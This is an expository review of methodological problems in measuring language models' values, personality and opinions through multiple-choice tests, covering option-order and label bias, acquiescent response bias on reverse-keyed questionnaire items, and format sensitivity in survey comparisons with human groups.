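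That model makes the strong assumption that the constant is the same for every pair of portfolios. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) randomized the order of options in questions about nuclear policy. On two-option questions about arms control, its GPT model chose the second option in 61.8% of 6,704 runs, the Claude model in 54.7% and the Gemini model in 49.9%. On questions about acquiring nuclear weapons, all three models' choices were split almost evenly between the two positions. This could happen even if p was not zero, because when v is much larger than p, the model picks the same content in either order, and randomization puts that content in each position about half the time.

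Even a correct estimate of v may not measure a value, because v includes the effect of everything that moves with the option, including its wording. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested three models that chose between the answers to legal questions without seeing the questions, with the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. Averaging over the positions changed the scores by at most 0.022, because shuffling doesn't stop a model from recognizing the correct answer without the question. A value question may have the same weakness if one option sounds more like something an assistant should say.

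### First-token probabilities and written answers

Most studies that measured these biases in open models, including Zheng and colleagues', compared the probabilities of "A", "B" and so on as the first token of the reply. The reply may not begin with an option letter, as in some of Hua and colleagues' templates. Suppose it starts with "A" 20% of the time, "B" 10% and the word "I" 70%. Under the first-token method, the model would appear to prefer A. But if 90% of the replies that start with "I" go on to choose B, the model's written answer is B 73% of the time.

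*Look at the Text* (2024) notes that earlier research on option order had examined only the first token, so it was unclear whether written answers were equally sensitive to order. The study compared written answers with first-token probabilities, before and after correction with PriDe, and found that instruction-tuned models were more robust than the first-token results had suggested. Some of the bias in the older work may therefore come from using first-token probabilities to determine the model's answer.

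A researcher can check for part of this problem by adding up the probabilities of all the valid labels. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* calls this sum the completeness index. If the sum is close to one, as it was for Wasson and colleagues' moral dilemmas, the model almost always begins its answer with a label. The first token and the written answer should then rarely differ, as long as the model is prompted for only a label.

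### Order sensitivity in decision models

Some of the newest evidence comes from decision models, which take a context and a list of options and return a probability for each option in one pass, without writing any text. Developers use them for narrow steps in larger systems, such as routing a customer's request or choosing an agent's next tool.

Liu, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, tested ten decision models, including OpenAI's Decisions API. They showed each question in as many orders as it had options, so that each option appeared once in each position. They then computed a worst-case accuracy, which counts a question only if the model answers it correctly in every order. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, worst-case accuracy was between 13.5% and 64.2% lower than average accuracy, depending on the model. The gap grew with the number of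 options. On a set of customer requests, the Decisions API's worst-case accuracy was 97.8% of its average accuracy with four options and 44.2% with 151. Part of this decline comes from the measure, since the model has to answer a question with 151 options correctly in 151 orders.

PriDe didn't help when Liu and colleagues applied it to a model they had trained. The average gap between ordinary and worst-case accuracy rose from 10.4 points to 12.5. They suspect that estimates from the smaller datasets were noisy and that most of the sensitivity was specific to each question. A model may favor the first option in one question and the last in another, and no single prior can correct both. This is a reason not to assume that one correction fits a whole questionnaire. It does not refute the earlier results, though, because Liu and colleagues corrected for positions instead of letters and looked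 at individual questions, while Zheng and colleagues compared averages across letters.

Changing the model's attention, the mechanism that lets one token draw on others, did eliminate the effect of option order. In "tree attention", each option can draw on the question but not on the other options, and every option starts from the same position. A model trained this way matched the average accuracy of the ordinary one, so a model can perform well without being sensitive to order. Researchers who can use a model only through a company's interface can't make this change.

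Khan and Logesh (2026), in *Maya a1*, examined Laya, the decision model that gave "A" almost the same probability for "poor people" and "rich people". Laya scores an identical marker in front of each option, and in this study the options had no letters. Reordering them still changed its answer to 25.8% of 951 questions. The rate was 54% in the third of questions where Laya was least confident and 8% in the third where it was most confident. Label bias cannot explain these changes, so position can matter by itself, at least in a model of this kind.

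Khan and Logesh then trained Laya further on 2,818 examples. The rate of changed answers fell to 11.4% when the options stayed in a fixed order during training, to 7.2% when they were shuffled, and to 0.5% with a layout similar to tree attention. Another language model wrote and labeled the questions, which makes the accuracy figures less certain. This matters less for the rate of changed answers, since an answer can change whether or not the label is right.

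### Chat models in 2026

On knowledge questions, the largest chat models are now much less sensitive to order than the models of 2023. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment of moving the correct answer through all four positions on MMLU. When models answered directly, without worked examples, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced DeepSeek-V4's gap to 1.5 points and left GPT-5.2's unchanged.

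Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length before answering as nearly immune to the bias, but they tested such reasoning only on two DeepSeek models. Liu and colleagues note that longer reasoning does not always reduce the bias. The bias also varies with the language of the test. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning. Because the letters always ran from A to D, the study doesn't show whether the remaining bias comes from position or from labels.

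*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports a similar result on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Shuffling the options changed the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about 0.1 points. Frontier models switched between right and wrong answers on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions, and small models did so on 25% to 30%. The switches were equally common in both directions, which the paper interprets as a sign of randomness rather than position bias. But the same balance could arise if option order affected different questions in different ways.

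A strong model usually knows the answer to these questions, so v is large and even a considerable p would rarely change the choice. On questions about preferences, order still strongly affects some current models. In Yazan's test, swapping two attributes changed the winner least often for GPT-5.6-Terra and most often for Claude-Sonnet-5. Their position bias was 0.07 and 0.45 respectively, on a scale from 0 (position makes no difference) to 1 (the model always chooses the same position). These figures are not directly comparable with those from the knowledge tests, which used different models and measured accuracy.

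## Personality scores: trait or response bias

A rating scale is a multiple-choice question whose options run in order from low to high, so a model that favors one option shifts its score in one direction. This bias can look like a trait, because a model that always picks "Very Accurate" seems to agree with every statement. Since 2023, researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether models' scores reflect the content of the statements the models rate.

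### The first reliability tests

Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, gave about 1,000 Big Five items to five base models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. They counted the most probable option as the model's answer. They proposed that a reliable test must at least meet a condition they called option-order symmetry, which means that reversing the order of the options should not change the answers.

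With lettered options, none of the five models met this condition. Reversing the order lowered OPT-13B's neuroticism score from 3.55 to 2.38 and raised OPT-30B's from 2.67 to 3.31. Without letters, all five models passed, but only because they ignored the statements. Four of them chose "Very Accurate" for every item, wherever it stood in the list, and the fifth chose "Very Inaccurate" for nearly every item. The four had identical scores:

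| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four models | 3.38 | 3.10 | 3.28 | 2.92 | 3.62 |
| Human average | 3.44 | 3.60 | 3.41 | 3.66 | 2.80 |

The models' scores depend only on the design of the test, even though they look plausible next to the human averages. "Very Accurate" counts as 5 on a forward-keyed item, where agreement indicates more of the trait, and as 1 on a reverse-keyed item. If a share p of the items is forward-keyed, a respondent who always answers "Very Accurate" scores 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. An openness score of 3.38 therefore means that about 60% of the openness items were forward-keyed. The problem is visible in the standard deviation of the item scores, which was about 2.0, compared with about 1.1 for people, because every item scored either 5 or 1.

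Song and colleagues also replaced the statement with an empty string. Each model's preferred answer to this blank item was also its answer to most of the real items. When they corrected for this preference with contextual calibration, the answers became more varied but still depended on the order of the options. The main results include no significance tests. None of the five models was instruction-tuned, so the study provides little evidence about chatbots.

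Gupta and colleagues tested ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 later that year. They used three prompts from earlier studies and a version of each with the scale reversed. For each trait, they compared the 60 item scores under one prompt with those under another, using the Mann–Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one set tend to be higher than those in the other. Six pairs of prompts and five traits gave 30 comparisons per model. The difference was statistically significant in 29 of them for ChatGPT, 26 for Llama-2-13B, 24 for Llama-2-7B and 19 for Llama-2-70B.

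These counts don't isolate the effect of reversing the scale, because half of the comparisons are between two reversed prompts. But for ChatGPT, Gupta and colleagues also compared every pair among the six prompts, and the scores differed for nearly all of them. Reversing the scale in the third prompt raised ChatGPT's openness score from 2.57 to 3.60.

Some of the scores suggest that the models were not responding to the statements. With the first prompt reversed, Llama-2-13B scored exactly 4.0 on neuroticism with a standard deviation of zero, so all 60 items scored 4. Its other four traits scored between 3.92 and 3.98. Since 27 of the 60 neuroticism items are reverse-keyed, either the model changed its answer on every one of them, or it gave the same answer throughout and the scoring did not reverse the scores for those items. The second seems more likely. If so, the significance tests still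 show that the prompt affected the answers, but the averages are not trait scores in the usual sense.

### The case for valid scores

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion about larger instruction-tuned models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), later published in a peer-reviewed version as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025). They applied the standards that psychologists use to judge a new test for people. Those standards require many respondents who differ from one another, so they used prompts to create the differences. Each prompt told the model to match one of 50 short self-descriptions, such as "I like to remodel homes". Combining these with five instructions and five ways of presenting the answer scale gave 1,250 simulated respondents for each of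 18 models. Each respondent rated 419 items from 13 tests. The model saw each item separately, so earlier items couldn't influence its answer.

They first measured reliability, or how consistently a respondent answers items about the same trait. A common measure is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when scores on all the items in a scale rise and fall together. Flan-PaLM 62B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, had alphas in the mid to high 0.90s, while its base version, PaLM 62B, had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67.

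A reliable test can still measure the wrong thing, so the study also tested validity in three ways. First, two tests of the same trait should agree. The average correlation between the 300-item inventory and a shorter Big Five test was 0.90 for both Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, and close to zero for the base versions of Llama 2. Second, scores on different traits should agree much less, and the larger instruction-tuned models came closest to this. Third, the scores should correlate with other measures as they do in people. For example, agreeable people tend to score low on aggression, and so did the agreeable respondents that the larger models simulated.

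The strongest part of the case is that the models' questionnaire scores correlated with the personality expressed in their writing. Serapio-García and colleagues used adjectives such as "silent" and "talkative" to set up characters at nine levels of each trait. Between the lowest and highest levels, Flan-PaLM 540B's median score moved by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4. Four large models then wrote social media posts as the same characters, and separate software rated the personality expressed in the posts. The average correlation between questionnaire scores and post ratings was 0.67, compared with 0.38 for people in earlier research.

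The survey *Humanizing LLMs* (2025) describes further tests of stability. Huang and colleagues compared models' answers across 2,500 configurations that varied the instructions, the items, the language, and the labels and order of the choices. In another study, GPT-3.5 and Alpaca-7B, a small open model, were almost as stable as people. Scores that stay stable across thousands of configurations can't be the product of a single layout, but they could still come from a response bias if a model's tendency to agree persists when the instructions or the language change.

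Gupta and colleagues objected to using a single model to simulate a population. They compared it to asking one person to play many characters, giving each character the test, and concluding from the results that the test is valid. Their objection raises the question of whose personality the correlations describe, even if the correlations are correct.

### Separating trait from bias

Meyer and colleagues treated each of 56 instruction-tuned models as one respondent, without giving it a character to play, and compared the models with people who had taken the same tests in earlier research. They used 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five were the Big Five scales of the 300-item inventory, for which they had answers from 20,993 people. The other 24 measured willingness to take risks, through questionnaires or tasks such as choosing between lotteries.

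Their analysis rests on a simple equation for the answer that a respondent gives to an item:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer and m is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The respondent's trait level is θ. The keying k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed item, so the trait pushes answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions. The response bias b pushes them in the same direction, upward if it is positive. The last term, ε, is noise, which mostly cancels out when a scale has many items. What remains is:

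average answer to forward-keyed items = θ + b

average answer to reverse-keyed items = 2m − θ + b

The second average uses the raw answers, before any recoding. Solving the two equations gives the trait and the bias:

θ = m + (forward average − reverse average) / 2

b = (forward average + reverse average) / 2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items of a five-point extraversion scale and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed items. It agrees, on the whole, both that it is outgoing and that it is reserved. The trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4, slightly above the midpoint, and the bias toward agreement is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8. A researcher who used only the forward-keyed items would report a score of 4.2, a clear extravert. A researcher who used only the reverse-keyed items would recode 3.4 as 6 − 3.4 = 2.6 and report a mild introvert. A scale with equal numbers of both would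 give 3.4, because the bias raises the forward-keyed scores as much as it lowers the recoded reverse-keyed scores.

The same equation shows what makes respondents differ from one another. If they differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with "I worry about things" agree less with "I keep my cool", and the two averages are negatively correlated. If they differ mainly in bias, those who agree more with one statement also agree more with the other, and the correlation is positive. When trait and bias are independent, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait:

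Cov(forward average, reverse average) = σ²(b) − σ²(θ)

The sign therefore shows which of the two varies more. Meyer and colleagues found opposite signs in people and models on every trait:

| Trait | People | 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
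| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

The last column leaves out five models that gave the same number for all 300 items. These models are the purest cases of response bias, but the correlations stay clearly positive without them.

When noise is negligible, a correlation of ρ means that bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences. For neuroticism, this is (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% in models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% in people. Across the five traits, bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of the differences between people.

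These percentages describe differences between respondents, so they can't show by themselves that models have no traits. If every model were equally and strongly agreeable, the trait would not vary, and bias would account for 100% of the differences. The models' estimated trait scores cluster near the midpoint of the scale, which is evidence against this possibility, at least for the panel as a whole. But half of the models have no more than about 7.5 billion parameters, and the largest ones might not follow the same pattern.

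### Why consistent answers can mislead

Response bias can produce a high Cronbach's alpha, which researchers often cite as evidence that a scale measures something real in a model. Suppose a set of models ignored the statements and differed only in how strongly they agreed with everything. On a scale of ten forward-keyed items, a model that scored high on one item would score high on all of them, so every pair of items would have a correlation of 1.

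If five of the ten items are reverse-keyed, the models that score highest on the forward-keyed items score lowest on the reverse-keyed ones after recoding. Of the 45 possible pairs of items, 20 have the same keying and a correlation of 1, and 25 have opposite keying and a correlation of −1. The average correlation is (20 − 25)/45, or about −0.11. The scale that looked perfectly consistent before the reversal now has no consistency, even though the models are the same.

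Meyer and colleagues define a test's response orthogonality as the degree to which it contains items on which trait and bias push answers in opposite directions. They measure it as the proportion of reverse-keyed items, from zero for a test with only one kind of keying to 0.5 for a balanced one. Across the 29 instruments, this proportion correlated at −0.95 with the models' consistency. On scales with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced scales, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −0.52 on one task.

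People's answers also became less consistent as the proportion of reverse-keyed items rose, but the relationship was much weaker than for the models (−0.41, 95% CI −0.68 to −0.05), and their answers to balanced scales were still clearly consistent. On scales with few reverse-keyed items, people were less consistent than the models, so unusually high consistency isn't necessarily a sign of a stronger trait.

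The same problem affects tasks that have no statements to agree with. In a lottery task, a model that prefers the option labeled "B" will look like a risk-taker if B is always the riskier lottery. Meyer and colleagues found that behavioral tasks followed the same pattern as questionnaires and were, if anything, more sensitive to bias, so replacing a questionnaire with a task does not solve the problem by itself.

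The results don't fit the explanation that an odd feature of the prompt caused the pattern. The researchers varied whether the model could see earlier items, whether they used its written answer or its next-token probabilities, and which end of the scale came first. The correlation between reverse keying and consistency was between −0.83 and −0.95 in all ten conditions.

The second possible explanation is that models misread negation. Reverse-keyed items often contain a "not", which language models handle unreliably, so a model might respond to the content but get these items wrong. Yet when Meyer and colleagues used only reverse-keyed items without negation, the positive correlations in the table above changed by no more than 0.08. The impulsivity questionnaire in the risk battery also fits the general pattern, although only one of its 30 items contains an explicit negation.

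### Larger and proprietary models

Among the 46 open models, which have between 1 and 70 billion parameters, the bias fell only weakly as models grew. Its correlation with the logarithm of model size was between −0.14 and −0.25, depending on the trait, and was never statistically significant. Meyer and colleagues also tested ten proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and xAI in April and May 2026, and these showed less bias. Their typical bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice the median person's on openness and extraversion, and fell in between on neuroticism.

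A second comparison looks worse for the proprietary models. On 14 instruments that contain both kinds of item, the average absolute bias was 0.48 for open models, 0.23 for proprietary ones and 0.09 for the average person. The human figure comes from averaging everyone's answers together. The researchers prefer this method because it removes noise, but it also lets one person's habit of agreeing cancel another's habit of disagreeing. The comparison with the median person is probably fairer to the models. It suggests that the best of them have a moderate bias on personality items, much smaller than in the extreme cases among the open models.

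The bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51 on average) than on the personality scales (0.30). Meyer and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more discussion of personality tests, including how people respond to them. If so, a model could be less consistent on an unfamiliar questionnaire than on a famous one.

The cause of the bias is unclear. Training models to please users doesn't seem to explain it, because that should make them agree too much, and some models in the panel lean toward disagreement. The bias is also too stable to be noise, since a given model tends to lean the same way throughout an inventory. That consistency is weaker between questionnaires and tasks, so an estimate of a model's bias from one test is a poor basis for correcting its score on another.

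The study has several limitations. Each model answered at temperature zero, which can exaggerate a slight lean toward one answer. Meyer and colleagues doubt that sampling would change much, given how large the effects are, and they found the same pattern across instruments when they read the answer probabilities directly. They tested each model only in its default state, and ten proprietary models are too few for firm conclusions about that group. The response equation also leaves out other habits, such as a preference for extreme answers or for the midpoint. The tests were written for people, and an item such as "I like to go to parties" has no obvious meaning for a chatbot, so a model with a real disposition might have no sensible way to express it.

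### The order of the questions

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, instead varied the order of the questions, keeping the items and the answer scale the same. For each of 250 random orders, they asked the items one by one in a single conversation, so the questions and answers that preceded each item varied. The test combined a 44-item Big Five questionnaire with 27 items on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. They compared 23 open models at temperature zero.

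Larger models gave steadier answers, but some variation remained at every size. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to a question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Tosato and colleagues consider this a serious problem for uses that require predictable behavior, but the variation is fairly modest. A model that answers 4 in nine out of ten orders and 5 in the other has a standard deviation of exactly 0.3, and a trait score averages several items. A shift this small would rarely turn an agreeable model into a disagreeable one, but it could change which of two similar models scores higher.

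A researcher can prevent this effect by asking each item in a new conversation, as both Serapio-García and colleagues and Meyer and colleagues did, but that choice also affects the score. With reworded questions, keeping the conversation history made small models much more variable and the four largest ones steadier. Reasoning before answering generally increased the variation between conversations, including in two Claude models, even though most of the models with available token probabilities became more confident in each answer.

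Tosato and colleagues also tested whether the answers varied because the questionnaires were worded for humans. They rewrote items that presuppose a human life, so that "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied just as much as before. This is some evidence against the idea that models would answer consistently if the items suited them, but nobody has validated the new items, and the experiment measured variation between question orders, not response bias.

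The large models' average scores are harder to explain by response bias. Larger models described themselves as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, and as less neurotic, than smaller ones. Some of their scores lay outside the usual human range. To get such scores on the Big Five questionnaire, a model has to agree with flattering statements and disagree with unflattering ones, such as "Is sometimes rude to others" and "Starts quarrels with others". A model that agreed with everything could not get them. So the largest models appear to respond at least partly to the content of the items, which fits the weaker bias that Meyer and colleagues found in proprietary systems.

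### Whether the evidence for validity survives

Meyer and colleagues argue that researchers need to re-evaluate the reliability figures already published for language models, including those of Serapio-García and colleagues. The criticism has limited force for the main inventory in that earlier work, a 300-item test that both groups used. Between 40% and 60% of its items for each trait are reverse-keyed, so response bias alone would produce almost no consistency, as the ten-item example shows. Values of alpha above 0.90 must mean that the simulated respondents differed in how they responded to the content of the items.

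They differed, however, because the prompts described different people. The two studies measured different things, so both results can be correct. A large instruction-tuned model can answer a questionnaire consistently in the role of a given character, while models in their default states differ mainly in response bias. The validity evidence supports claims about characters that a prompt sets up, but it gives little support to the claim that one company's assistant is more agreeable than another's, which is how readers usually interpret a published table of scores.

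The social media posts have the same limitation. The description that made a character "extremely talkative" shaped both the questionnaire answers and the posts, so the two would agree even if the default assistant had no stable level of extraversion. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the prompts pushed the characters to the extremes of each trait. This gave them a wider range of trait levels than ordinary people have, which tends to produce higher correlations.

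Even for prompted characters, it is unclear how many separate traits the scores measure. In GPT-3.5, two tests of the same trait had an average correlation of 0.84, only 0.28 higher than the average for different traits, so the average for different traits was about 0.56 in absolute value. The same subtraction gives about 0.42 for GPT-4o. By contrast, Serapio-García and colleagues describe the Big Five traits in people as only weakly correlated. Some of the simulated respondents may have described themselves more favorably on every trait.

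Reverse-keyed items can't remove the tendency to give flattering answers. A model that selects answers to produce a flattering result, or that has learned which answers sound better, agrees with "Love to help others" and disagrees with "Use others for my own ends". Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the equation they use counts this pattern as trait. The 10–19% of the differences between models that they do not attribute to bias could therefore include differences in how favorably the models describe themselves.

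## Survey answers about opinions and cultural values

Opinion surveys share the weaknesses of personality questionnaires, but researchers often use them to compare a model with groups of people, not to place it on a scale as personality questionnaires do. For example, a researcher may report that a model is liberal or Western. This conclusion depends on which group's answers are closest to the model's, and a small change in the model's answers can change which group that is.

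### Nearest-group comparison

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced the usual method in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). The researcher gives the model a question from a public survey and uses the probabilities of the option letters as its distribution of answers, for example 70% "agree" and 30% "disagree". A human group's distribution is the share of its members who gave each answer. The researcher averages the distance between the model's and the group's distributions across all questions, and repeats this for each group. The model appears to represent the group with the smallest average distance.

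*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) summarizes two results of such comparisons. Santurkar and colleagues found that the models they studied leaned left. Durmus and colleagues used international surveys and found that Claude was biased toward the United States.

Comparing a model's survey answers with those of human groups always produces a nearest group, even when the model is far from all of them. If the model spreads its probability evenly across the answers, the comparison also favors groups with divided opinions. Suppose group X splits 55–45 on every question and group Y splits 90–10. A model that gives each answer 50% is 5 points away from X and 40 from Y, whichever side the groups favor. It will seem to represent X, although it favors neither answer.

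### Census questions and even answers

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, showed that this problem affects real results. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the U.S. Census Bureau runs yearly, to 43 models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The questions cover facts such as sex, health insurance and income. The human data came from about 3.2 million people.

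The researchers measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the options. They used normalized entropy, which is 1 when all options are equally likely and 0 when the model always gives the same answer. The entropy of people's answers varies greatly between questions. People divide almost equally on the question about sex, but most answer "No" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. Each base model's answers had about the same entropy on both questions.

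Differences between the base models came mostly from biases such as a tendency to choose the letter A. This tendency was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and it persisted when the researchers moved "A" to other places in the list, so it was at least partly a bias toward the label. Reversing the two answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2's responses imply a population with too many women instead of too many men.

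To remove these biases, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked each question with its options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders, and averaged the probabilities. The base models then gave almost equal probability to each option on every question. Instruction-tuned models varied more, but their answers were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

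If most models spread their answers almost evenly across the options, the group with the most evenly spread answers will usually be closest to them, as group X was in the example. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the opinion surveys that the earlier studies had used. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models were closest to people who were moderate, had lower incomes, or were Protestant or Catholic. In that survey, these groups had the most evenly spread answers in the political, income and religious categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models seemed to represent poorly, had the least evenly spread answers in their categories.

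These results come from older models. Evenly spread answers also don't prove that a model has no preference, because averaging over answer orders can hide one, as the earlier two-option example showed. Some of the small models that strongly favored the option labeled A may have had preferences that this method could not detect. Census questions are also an odd test for a chatbot, which has no sex or health insurance, but the opinion surveys don't have this problem.

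### Forced and open answers

A multiple-choice survey also assumes that the model would take a side at all. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption with the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "The rich are too highly taxed". The four possible answers range from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers give two coordinates from −10 to 10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

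Ten of 12 earlier studies that gave this test to language models used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. When Röttger and colleagues left out such instructions, all ten models they tested often failed to choose. A version of Mistral 7B gave the most usable answers, covering 75.8% of the propositions. Four other models, including both versions of GPT-4, gave none. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 95% emphasized that the model could not express an opinion, and 63% presented arguments for both sides. Instructions such as "You have to pick one of the four options" produced more answers from most models, but the models often did not give these answers by default.

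Röttger and colleagues then forced Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5 to answer and tried ten wordings of the question before each proposition, changing nothing else. Telling GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition moved its coordinates from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). The largest shift for each model was greater than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, as the test's website placed them in 2020. Depending on the wording, GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral did so on 14. Both models still stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

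In the last experiment, the models wrote freely, for example in a blog post, with instructions to take a clear stance. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when it picked an option and mostly disagreed when it wrote freely. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. Röttger and colleagues found that most of the changes moved the models to the right on economic questions and toward the libertarian side on social ones.

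All the changes went from agreement to disagreement, which a response bias could also explain. A model might tend to agree when it picks an option, or to disagree when it writes. Because the test gives agreement a political meaning, either tendency would shift the model's coordinates. Open answers are closer to how people use chatbots, but they can contain a response bias too. Röttger and colleagues recommend limiting claims about a model's opinions to the setting tested.

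### Format changes and differences between countries

The models in that study were small or are now old. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five larger ones: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used 180 questions, each with a four-point scale, from international surveys that people in 15 countries had answered. One question was "How important is religion in your life?", with answers from "Very important" to "Not at all important".

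The researchers changed two features of the format:

- **Direction.** In one version, 1 meant "Very important" and 4 meant "Not at all important". In the other, the answers ran in the opposite order, so that 1 meant "Not at all important".
- **Reply type.** The model had to reply either with the number alone or with the exact text of the answer.

They asked each question three times at temperature zero and averaged the results. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, with adjacent answers 0.33 apart, and measured the effect of a format change as the difference between the model's average answers in the two formats. As a benchmark, they used the standard deviation between countries on these questions, which was 0.114. A format change would have an effect of about this size if it moved a third of the answers one step in the same direction and left the rest unchanged.

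All five models' answers changed significantly with the format, and the effects often exceeded 0.114. The true shifts may be larger than reported. The published formula multiplies each format's average by its share of the answers, which would halve the difference if the two formats had equal numbers of answers. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in an average. The experiment can't separate position bias from label bias, because the option labeled 1 always came first.

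Effects this large make rankings of models against countries unreliable. Suppose three countries average 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 on a topic, and a model averages 0.42 in one format and 0.58 in the other. The model is nearest to the first country in one format and the third in the other, so a researcher who used only one format would report a cultural similarity that the other format contradicts. In a ranking of 15 countries, those next to each other are usually much less than one standard deviation apart, so even a smaller effect could change which country is nearest to the model.

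The same shift matters less if the model has a large lean. If it averages 0.95 in one format and 0.79 in the other, it is above all three countries both times, so the researcher could say which side of them it is on, but not how far away it is. An average over 180 questions also doesn't show how much the answer to each question changed. The answers may have changed a lot on topics where the model had only a weak preference and very little on others.

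### Ratings of cover letters

Khan and colleagues also looked for cultural preferences that a model might show without being asked about its values. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. The five models then rated the letters. The researchers describe four changes to this procedure as non-semantic, meaning that they should not change what the question means, but some fit this description better than others.

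| Change | What it alters | Effect, lowest to highest | Dimensions with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale with 4, 5 or 6 points | The available answers | 0.031–0.088 | 5 of 6 |
| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | The task | 0.025–0.168 | 3 of 6 |
| Hiring manager, career coach or job applicant | The role | 0.064–0.367 | 3 of 6 |
| With or without a request for reasons | The reasoning | 0.015–0.770 | 3 of 6 |

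Only the change of scale is close to a pure format change, and its effects were small. Even this change alters more than the format, because the five-point scale adds a neutral answer, which completely changed GPT-4o's results in another of the researchers' tests. The change of role had a larger maximum effect than the change of scale, as measured by the standard deviation between the three versions.

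The three roles differ in more than their titles, because only the hiring manager works for an organization "focused on improvement and progress". The role had its largest effect on the preference between long-term and short-term orientation, which this phrase could plausibly influence.

The largest effect, 0.770, came from asking for reasons, which also changes more than the format. The prompt's instructions put the reasoning before the rating, but its template puts the rating first, so it is unclear how often the reasoning could have influenced the rating. The cover letter ratings therefore depend on the procedure, but most of the large effects are not evidence of sensitivity to format. The evidence for format sensitivity comes mainly from the survey questions.

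### Evidence for stable leanings

Moore and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about consistency. They used GPT-4 to create more than 8,000 questions, including translations, on over 300 topics, then checked whether a model's answers stayed similar across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open answers, and four languages. On their measure, 0 means identical answers, and a complete switch between two options scores about 0.46. On related questions about controversial U.S. topics, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 averaged 0.19 and people averaged 0.29. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as people across paraphrases.

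The comparison with people favors the models because Moore and colleagues used probabilities for the models but single answers for the human participants. A person who changes from "yes" to "no" counts as a complete reversal, while a model whose probability of "yes" falls from 60% to 40% counts as only a small change. A model that gives both answers 50% every time would score a perfect 0. Base models were generally more consistent than their fine-tuned versions in this study, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had found that base models' survey answers were spread almost evenly across the options.

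Models were also more consistent on uncontroversial topics, but a bias toward "yes" could explain part of this. A "yes" answer meant support for the topic in 94% of the uncontroversial U.S. questions and 65% of the controversial ones, so a model that always said "yes" would contradict itself more often on controversial topics. The bias can't easily explain why the larger chat models did as well as people on those topics. Moore and colleagues consider consistency necessary for having a value, but not sufficient.

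Model size may partly explain the difference from Röttger and colleagues' results, since their paraphrase test used a seven-billion-parameter model and GPT-3.5. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes earlier research on survey questions in which larger models were generally more robust, but all models remained sensitive to paraphrases and option order.

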